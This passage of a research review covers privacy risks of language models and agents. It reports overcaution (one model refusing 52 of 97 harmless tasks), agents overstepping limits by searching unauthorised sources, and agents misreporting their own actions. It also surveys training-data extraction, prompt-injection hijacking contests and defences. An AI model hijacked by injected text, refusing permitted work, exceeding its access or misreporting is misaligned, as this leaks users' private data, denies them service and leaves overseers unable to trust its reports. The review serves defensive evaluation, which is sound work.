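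Even these rates may overstate memorisation. Many email addresses follow a pattern such as first name, dot, last name, so a model can guess them from a person's name and employer. When the model produced the correct email address, on average about 90% of that address already appeared in the prompt, compared with 50% in the other cases. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax. In cases with little overlap, the rates fell almost to zero. Eight membership inference methods also did little better than chance.

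A correct guess still exposes someone's address, so these cases matter for privacy. But they need a different remedy, because removing the address from the training data wouldn't stop the model from inferring it.

Much larger models can sometimes recall addresses rather than guess them. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, removed addresses with obvious patterns from the Enron corpus and tested models on 200 that remained. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, gave the right address for 15.5% of the names within ten tries, compared with 0.5% for Qwen3-8B. The method and data both differ from Luo's, so the gap between the two studies could come from model size, repeated tries or the many copies of the Enron emails online.

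### Later training can make old data easier to extract

Zhang and Mireshghallah then trained the models further on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses or other personal data. Afterward, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 74 of the 200 addresses (37%), up from 31 (15.5%). Its refusal rate didn't change. The models produced none of 100 invented addresses, which suggests that they were recalling real ones rather than just guessing more freely.

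The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the team reported the point in training where each model recalled the most. The invented addresses also contained arbitrary numbers, so they may have been harder to guess than the real ones. Still, the result is worrying because developers might not think to repeat a privacy test after such harmless training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found a similar effect in six smaller models that had learned Enron names and addresses and then seemed to forget some of them. Further training without real private records raised the recovery rate by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a matched comparison, the rate rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had learned the addresses, but did not rise in one that had never seen them. The effect was much weaker when the developers had explicitly trained the model to unlearn the information.

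If the office assistant's company buys a model and fine-tunes it, the supplier's test results may no longer apply. The company should test whether the supplier's training data, as well as its own, can be extracted from the fine-tuned version.

### Fine-tuning on private records

Noor and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how repetition affects extraction. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on a dataset containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1 to 50 times. They then gave each model the text before one of these details and checked whether its answer contained the detail.

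The models rarely reproduced details that appeared once in the training data, but extraction rose steeply with repetition. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of details that appeared five times, 64.4% at ten times and 94.7% at twenty. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten times, but 61.7% at fifty. The safe number of repetitions may therefore differ between models.

Each group of details appeared a different number of times, so some groups might have been easier to memorise. To check this, the team repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, using the same 50 details at every frequency. The rate rose from zero for one appearance to 36% for five, 90% for ten and 98% for fifty, which leaves little doubt that repetition was the cause.

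The extraction rate for Enron emails on a single try also rose with model size, from 0.76% in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to 3.07% in the one with 12 billion. The fine-tuning results might therefore be worse for the much larger models that companies often use, although nobody in these studies ran the same experiment on them.

Leakage from real records can be less predictable than leakage from invented ones. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers invented financial records and real German hospital records, including 26,306 discharge summaries. Fine-tuning increased leakage of every type of personal information in the invented data. Results for the real data were mixed. Details with a regular structure, such as dates and postal codes, sometimes became harder to extract, but names remained a risk.

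### What deduplication, filtering and private training achieve

Since repetition has such a strong effect, the simplest remedy is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. In the Gemma-2-2B test, cutting each detail from fifty appearances to one would have lowered the rate from 98% to zero. That is a best case because the repeated examples were identical. In the company's emails, one customer's phone number might appear in twenty different messages. Software that looks for duplicate messages would keep them all, so the company would have to search for the number itself.

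Filtering can remove personal details from the training data or block memorised text in the output. According to Luo and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues found that some leakage persisted after scrubbing. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) shows that an output filter for exact matches can miss memorised text that the model has changed slightly. Such changes may not help the victim when personal data leaks, since a phone number with added spaces is still the same number.

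Differentially private training adds noise and uses clipping, which limits how much each example can change the model. Noor and colleagues compared the full method with clipping alone. The table shows how many repetitions it took for a model to reproduce at least half of the details, and how well the model did on a language reasoning task with three possible answers.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Differentially private training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, private training |
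|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never, up to 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never, up to 50 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never, up to 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never, up to 50 | Never, up to 50 | Never, up to 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone delayed extraction in two models but made it worse in Gemma-3-1B, where the extraction rate at fifty repetitions rose from 61.7% to 83.3%. With the full method, the models reproduced none of the details in 9,600 tests, and drawing ten random samples per detail also produced none.

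This result is impressive, but only 960 of the 9,600 tests involved details that appeared fifty times, and those tests reused the same 80 details. The formal guarantee also weakens when a detail appears in many examples, so it does not ensure the zero recovery rate observed at fifty repetitions. A stronger attack might still recover something.

The privacy protection greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma-1B did about as well as random guessing on the reasoning task, while Gemma-2-2B lost about 13 percentage points. A company might accept Gemma-2-2B's loss for a narrow task, but VaultGemma-1B's accuracy was too low to be useful.

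VaultGemma also shows that differentially private training protects only the data used in that stage. Google trained the model with differential privacy from the start, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation of the original training data. But when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it reproduced 45.8% of the details that appeared fifty times in the new data. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records therefore can't protect them just by choosing a privately trained base model.

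### Why rates for famous books don't apply to customer records

The 96% figure in the *Harry Potter* results is the share of one book that was extracted, and that book was chosen partly because it was likely to be memorised. A rate for customer records would be the share of many separate people whose details leak, so the results don't imply that an attacker could recover 96% of a company's customer records.

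Famous books also appear online many times, as full copies and in quotations and reviews. Several models from different companies had memorised the same widely quoted passages of *Beloved* but little else of the book. Most customers' details appear in far fewer places, which should make them harder to extract.

An attacker also needs less inside knowledge to extract a book than to extract a customer's address from an old email. Anyone can look up the book's first sentence and check the output against a printed copy. The text that came before the customer's address is normally private, and an attacker who receives an address may not know whether the model invented it. This protects personal data only partly, because the attacker can test an email address or phone number by using it.

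A low average rate is less reassuring for personal records than for books, because a few words from a novel do little harm, while a single phone number may be all an attacker wants. The average can also hide the people most at risk. In the company's old emails, these might be staff whose phone numbers appear in every signature and customers who write most often.

The company could measure its own risk by adding invented customers to the fine-tuning data, some mentioned once and others as often as its most frequent correspondents. It would keep a second invented group out of the data for comparison. If the fine-tuned model reproduces details from the first group but not the second, it has memorised those details, and real customers who appear equally often are probably at risk too.

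## How often do agents leak data they are given to work with?

An office assistant can leak customers' data even if its model was never trained on the company's old emails, because it reads live records while it works. Published rates for such leaks range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a leak and how hard they tried to cause one.

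### What can leak, and by which route

An agent handles private data in at least five places. An attacker can extract the data with an injection, or the agent can disclose it carelessly during ordinary work.

| Where the data is | What an attacker might get | How the office assistant might leak it by itself |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Internal rules, or a password that someone unwisely wrote there | It quotes an internal refund limit to a customer |
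| Retrieved documents | A supplier's contract | It attaches the whole price list to answer a question about one price |
| Memory | Notes on earlier customers | It mentions one customer's complaint to another |
| Tool results | Database records | It copies a full record into a reply that needed only a delivery date |
| Credentials | The key to the mailbox | It pastes a key into an error report |

An agent's leak rate under attack and its leak rate in ordinary use measure different risks. If 1% of attacks succeed, the damage depends on how many people attack. An agent that discloses something it shouldn't in 1% of its ordinary replies, and sends 500 replies a day, leaks data about five times a day without any attacker. Most of those leaks would probably reach people with no interest in the data, whereas an attacker chooses what to take.

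### The NIST hijacking experiment

In January 2025, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team used AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, added some scenarios of its own, and counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The centre's staff and testers from the UK's AISI then used some of the tasks in the simulated office to develop new attacks against this particular model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings.

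Both tests used the same model. The 11% result showed only that it resisted attacks that were public before its release, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those.

The team also looked separately at five attacker aims: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, disclosing a login code, sending phishing emails, and stealing files for ransom. On average, 57% of attacks succeeded on the first try, but the rate varied widely between aims. CAISI reports a low rate for stealing files, one of the most damaging outcomes. The 57% isn't a leak rate, because only some of the five aims involved disclosing data.

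When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. It would have been much higher if the attempts were independent, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time, while others needed only a few more tries. A company that sees an attack fail once can't tell whether it would succeed after a few more attempts.

### Public competitions

Researchers also offer prizes to the public, because a few government testers can try only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one such contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every job. According to Gray Swan, attack success rates ranged from 1.47% to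 6.49% across models.

The rates also varied with the attacker's aim and route:

| Attacker's aim | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

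For confidential data, indirect injections succeeded nearly four times as often as direct ones. This is a concern for the office assistant, which regularly reads mail from strangers. The gap may partly reflect which jobs the players chose to attack by each route, since the jobs were not assigned at random.

The rates in the table are much higher than the overall rate of about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Zou and colleagues define the success rate per user session, and one session can contain many attempts, which may explain the difference.

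They later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One try was enough to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. For most models, ten tries were enough in nearly all the jobs. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, so they don't show how hard it is to find a new one.

In a follow-up contest focused on indirect prompt injection, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that call tools, as the office assistant does, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and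 2.5% against coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Players could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, unlike a stranger writing to the office assistant. But the contest was stricter than real life in one way. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, even though mentioning a leak afterwards does not undo the harm to the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply.

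Contests also help buyers compare models, because the same crowd attacks all of them. In this contest, each player saw the models under random false names, so a model's reputation could not influence the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that security did not always rise with capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively.

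Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the most resistant model may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

Two smaller contests came closer to measuring leaks because they asked players to find planted secrets. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event with 217 active players. About 74.6% solved the data extraction tasks, and 82.5% solved those that only required manipulating the output. Nearly everyone completed the introductory task, but about a third completed the last one, which had several layers of defence.

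In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific institutes spent three hours trying to extract secrets from seven simulated applications. In at least one application, the secret was in the system instructions. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the Singaporean agency that organised the event, gives success rates of 22% to 48% in English, depending on the category of attack, and 26% to 59% in the testers' regional languages. One category of attack succeeded less often in regional languages than in English, and another succeeded about as often. Still, a company whose customers write in several languages should test its assistant in all of them. The applications ran on two models with 27 billion parameters each, and larger models might have leaked less.

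### Personal data an agent sees during a task

Most attacks in the large contests did not target personal data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured leaks of personal data directly, using AgentDojo's simulated bank and its invented customers. While working on a customer's request, the agent encountered an injected instruction to email personal details to an attacker. The team counted an attack as successful if any sensitive detail leaked.

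Across 16 tasks and four versions of the attack, the six models leaked some data about 20% of the time on average. Llama 4 was an outlier at about 40%. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average was about 15%. Rates were highest in tasks that required the agent to retrieve data or handle an authorisation, probably because the attacker's request then looked much like the real one. The office assistant mostly does retrieval tasks of this kind, since most of its work is looking up customer records.

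Models leaked some kinds of data much more often than others. Five of the six models never disclosed a password when the attacker sought only that, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked other personal details in 93% of cases when the attacker sought them. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which seems likely, since a password is often more obviously secret than an address. Some models did disclose passwords in other versions of the attack, so a company shouldn't rely on the model to protect its keys.

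### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose data because it misjudges what a task requires. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentDAM* with 246 tasks on working copies of three websites: a discussion forum, a shop and a platform for software projects. For each task, the agent received an invented chat or email thread that contained both the information it needed and irrelevant private details. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The team counted a leak if an irrelevant private detail appeared in anything the agent typed.

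| Agent's model | Tasks with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 40.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 35.0% |

All of these agents completed less than half of their tasks, so the low leak rates may partly reflect agents that gave up before typing anything. But failure can't explain all the differences, because GPT-4o mini leaked about four times as often as the Llama models while completing about as many tasks.

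Agents leaked most often when they had to write at length. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, 22 of the 42 that involved messaging a shop, and 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The office assistant writes free text all day, which is the riskier kind of task.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models seem more careful when asked whether they should share a detail than they are in action. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because the privacy scores it lists for the agents are identical to the agents' task completion rates. With the privacy scores from the main results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well in action as in its answers, and the two Llama models did better in action. Testing what an agent does is still the safer method, but asking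 a model does not always overstate how careful it is.

Newer agents complete more tasks, which gives them more opportunities to leak data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, deciding on a refund or helping a customer with a delivery. The data was unsorted, as it would be in a real office, so the agents had to choose what to open. None was fully correct and safe throughout, and they often finished a task but opened records they didn't need or shared data with the wrong people.

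Baek and colleagues leave a test case out of the safety score if the agent fails before it has a chance to break the safety rule. For example, if the welcome email must not mention the new employee's health, an agent that never sends the email can't break that rule, so they mark the case "not applicable". They also report how many such cases there were, because an agent that rarely reaches the risky step could earn a high score from a few easy cases.

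Some agents also misreported their own actions, which is another reason to check the outgoing emails directly.

Carelessness and attack can also combine to cause leaks. *GapLeak* (2026) studies web agents that lack a piece of information they need. These agents turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but weren't authorised to use, and misleading guidance on a website then induced them to disclose what they had gathered. Similarly, an office assistant that can't find an order number might search old complaints for it, and the contents of those complaints would then be in the text it uses to write its reply.

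### Memory and messages between agents

An agent's long-term memory can leak data long after the task that needed it, and it can hold data that nobody chose to store. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. The office assistant's customers couldn't ask the company to delete such notes if neither they nor the company knew the notes existed.

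Storing each user's memories separately does not prevent an agent from leaking them. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) discusses two tests of attacks on memory. In one, the testers recovered private interactions just by querying the agent. In the other, a malicious tool obtained memories that the system stored separately for each user. The storage may have worked as designed in both cases, because the agent was allowed to read the memories and passed them on.

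Even without an attack, an agent can also bring up remembered details in unrelated conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for this, and *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning can make it worse. A model trained to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute while helping with a visa application. Further training can also make memorised training data easier to extract, so a company that fine-tunes its model has two reasons to repeat its privacy tests.

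*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) measures whether someone can infer private facts that are in no single memory by combining notes from different sessions. If the office assistant had noted that a customer wanted deliveries sent to a hospital ward, and later that she had cancelled her sports subscription, it could probably guess something about her health that she never told the company. A search for markers wouldn't find this leak, because the guess is not a copy of anything stored.

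In systems with several agents, data also moves between the agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran five models through 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, producing 4,979 valid runs. A typical scenario had 29 private details, of which the task needed only three. Any other detail that appeared where it did not belong counted as a leak. Half of the scenarios had no attacker, so the leak rates combine runs with and without an attacker.

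| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer of a group of agents | 27.2% |
| Memory shared by the group | 46.7% |
| Messages between the agents | 68.8% |

Dividing the work among several agents reduced leaks in the final answers but spread more data inside the system. In one healthcare example, a scheduling agent confirmed an appointment without revealing anything private, but it had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. In 41.7% of the runs with groups of agents, data leaked only internally, so a check of the final answers would have missed it.

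El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a leak when a company's own refund agent receives a phone number it doesn't need, though many companies wouldn't. They do so because privacy laws limit needless sharing inside an organisation too. Such sharing is also a practical risk, because internal messages often end up in logs and an attacker who hijacks the refund agent can steal whatever the other agents have sent it. Still, the 68.8% is less alarming than the same share of records reaching strangers would be.

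In the study's test on 1,000 labelled passages, a search for markers found only 8% of the leaks, partly because many of the private details had no marker. Adding a search for recognisable formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. Most of the rest were paraphrases, which took a second model to detect. An expert checked 100 of the reported leaks and agreed with 94.

### Government comparisons of models

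In September 2025, the US government tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login credentials.

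A buyer would need the underlying rates to judge the risk, because "twelve times as likely" could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%. The announcement also has a political purpose, with the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but presentation alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reported a better result for a Chinese model, which Z.ai had released in June for anyone to download. CAISI used HijackEval, its private test, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, attacker's aim and document type, the testers found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

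The testers then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This part of the test covered only one attacker goal and one delivery method, and CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. As in the 2025 experiment, a good result against known attacks was a poor predictor of results against new ones.

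CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a company that uses the model through Z.ai's service might see different results. CAISI tested the American models with the protections that the public gets, so those results might not hold without them. A company that runs an open model itself has to add any such protections.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Year | Model | What counted | Attempts allowed | Rate |
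|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hijacking | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agent completed the attacker's task | 1 | 11% with old attacks, 81% with new ones |
| CAISI, five aims | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | 1 or 25 | 57% after 1, 80% after 25 |
| Zou and colleagues | 2025 | 22 models | Agent disclosed confidential data | Many; rate per session | 7.8% direct, 29.8% indirect |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 2025 | 6 models | Any sensitive detail reached the attacker | 1 per case | About 20% |
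| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 2025 | 6 models | Agent typed a needless private detail; no attacker | 1 per task | 9.8% to 45.9% |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 2025 | Contest applications | Player solved a data extraction task | Many, over ten days | 74.6% of players |
| NIST, DeepSeek | 2025 | R1-0528 | Agent followed malicious instructions | – | 12 times the US models' rate |
| IMDA | 2026 | Two 27B models | Player found a planted secret | Many, over three hours; rate per attempt | 22% to 48% in English, 26% to 59% in regional languages |
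| El Yagoubi and colleagues | 2026 | 5 models | Needless private detail in a group's answer or messages | 1 per scenario | 27.2% of answers, 68.8% of messages |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmful action, usually concealed | Many; rate per attempt | 0.5%, 8.5% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Agent hijacked | Best of 31 public attacks | 0% |

These rows can't be meaningfully averaged because they are percentages of different things. In the 2026 contest, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in each of its 37 scored scenarios, so the success rate is 8.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates are 0.5% by attempt and 35% by scenario.

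The rows also count different events. A leak can mean that an agent emailed a bank balance to a criminal or that it told a colleague's agent more than it should have. Several rows include hijackings in which no data leaked.

Results depend as much on how hard the attackers tried as on the model, as the 11% and 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. Even results from the same test can be unfair to some models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker from Gray Swan that tries to hijack agents partway through 85 recorded tasks. The report urges caution in comparing models, because the attacker had trained against Claude models and a recorded task may unfold oddly when a different model takes over.

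Most of the models in the table are at least a year old, and suppliers have replaced many of them. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. Indirect injections were more effective than direct ones across 22 models, and long messages leaked more than short form entries across six models. The office assistant's company could use these patterns to decide what to test first.

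## How far do the recommended mitigations reduce leaks and hijacking?

Developers publish figures for training models to resist injected instructions and for filtering what agents read and do. Both can lower attack success considerably, but attackers often still get through if they can keep trying. In researchers' benchmarks, designs that limit what untrusted text can influence have blocked nearly every attack, though agents that use them complete fewer tasks. OWASP also recommends human approval and narrower permissions, but doesn't say how much either helps.

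### Training models to resist injected instructions

A developer can train a model on documents and tool results that contain instructions, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This gives the model a strong tendency to stay on that task, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the same model, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two related models. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol has 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

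The indirect figure matters more for the office assistant, because most attacks will come by email. At a failure rate of 2.9%, an attacker who sends 50 emails would have about a 77% chance of hijacking the assistant at least once, if the attempts were independent. That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary attacker, since OpenAI's percentages come from its own test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach.

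Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on how it tested the model, includes results for repeated attempts. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks, collected from its public contests, in 37 scenarios. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for the older Fable 5. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate was 9.2% and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models were tested without prompt injection filters. In the scenarios where agents call tools, as the office assistant does, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts.

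These attacks were fixed in advance, and the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, citing the model's own system card. The later 4.8% comes from a larger set with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Anthropic also changed other parts of the test, but the new attacks probably explain much of the rise.

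It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from training against injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

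Caution can make a model less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, although no attack was present. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in a real office.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. In a public contest that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists for November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model's rules ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contests cover prompt injection and other ways of getting around a model's rules, so these figures aren't hijacking rates.

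### Filters on what the agent reads and does

Anthropic uses two filters in some of its products. The first, which it calls a probe, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The second blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the office assistant, the probe would check incoming emails, and the second filter would check database queries and outgoing replies.

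The table shows the system card's results with and without these filters. The browser test used both, in a setting called auto mode, and the other tests used only the probes. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Without filters | With filters |
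|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 200 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
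| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Fable 5 | 10 | 6.04%; 18 of 110 | 0.09%; 1 of 110 |

The probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. The attacker had 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios, so it still succeeded at least once in 36 of them. A supplier could make the probes look very effective or nearly useless by quoting only one of these figures.

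Anthropic says the coding test deliberately favoured the attacker, an automated system from Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A stranger writing to the office assistant wouldn't know its setup, and 200 suspicious emails should attract attention. The browser test was easier for the defender in one respect, because its attacks were originally developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Defences that do well against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, so the zeros in the browser rows may not hold against new attacks.

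The card also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter that passes dangerous cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this filter diverted about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from a response by the older model. Fable 5.1 was not hijacked in any of the 2,826 requests it answered itself, but the diverted requests may have contained the more aggressive attacks, so it might not have resisted them all. A company's tests should therefore cover any model that the supplier may substitute.

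Filters can also stop harmless messages. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't report how often Anthropic's filters do this. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of the office assistant's 500 daily emails, staff would have to handle five extra messages a day, which seems tolerable. At 20% they would have to handle a hundred, and the assistant would save much less work.

### Human approval and narrower permissions

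Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action and strict limits on tools, but his list gives no effect sizes.

The benefit of approval depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers catch. Suppose 2% of hostile emails would make the office assistant write a reply that leaks data. If the employee who approves replies stops nine out of ten of these, the leak rate falls to 0.2%. But someone has to read every reply, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good ones may catch far fewer than nine in ten bad ones. The company could measure the catch rate by occasionally adding bad drafts about invented customers to the queue and counting how many the staff stop.

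The information reviewers see probably matters as much as how carefully they read it. A hijacked assistant could describe a harmful reply as routine, so the approval screen should take the recipient's address and the record's owner from the application. The reviewer can then compare the two without relying on the assistant's explanation.

Automated approval avoids the problem of reviewers getting tired. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses auto mode to handle permissions by default. The browser results suggest that automated approval can work well, but they don't separate the approval filter's effect from that of the probes. The filter can also fail to recognise a harmful action, just as the probes can fail to recognise harmful text.

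Narrower permissions can limit leaks even if they don't make hijacking less likely. If the database account can open only the sender's own record, the company can check directly that other records stay blocked, without needing a success rate.

The drawback is that the assistant can no longer handle some legitimate requests. A customer who writes from a new address or asks about a parcel that her husband ordered would have to wait for a member of staff.

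### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simple rule in 2025 for deciding when an agent needs supervision, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. The rule concerns three properties:

- The agent reads input that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or send information out.

An agent may have any two of these without supervision. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the company should check them in some other reliable way.

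The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs a way to influence the agent, access to valuable data and a way to send that data out. The office assistant provides all three, since it reads mail from strangers, opens customer records and sends replies. The company could supervise the assistant or remove one of the three.

| Property removed | What the assistant would do | What could still go wrong |
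|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Handle only requests that employees write themselves | An employee might paste in a hostile email |
| Private data | Answer questions about opening hours and usual delivery times | It might send customers false information |
| Outward action | Look up records and prepare notes for staff | A misleading note might fool an employee |

The last column shows why an agent with only two of the properties isn't automatically safe. The rule mainly prevents data theft, so a company that is also concerned about errors or fraud has to consider those separately.

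The rule is also crude because it ignores the degree to which an agent has each property. An assistant that can open only the sender's own record still has all three, but it is much less dangerous than one that can open the whole database. The company could reasonably use the rule to find agents that need a closer look and then decide how much supervision each one needs.

The rule should apply to the whole system, not to each agent separately. If one agent reads email, a second looks up records and a third sends replies, no single agent has all three properties. But if text from an email can pass from the first agent to the others, an attacker has the same opportunity as with a single agent that has all three. Long-term memory can similarly carry a stranger's text into a later session, when the assistant has access to private data.

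### How CaMeL separates requests from data

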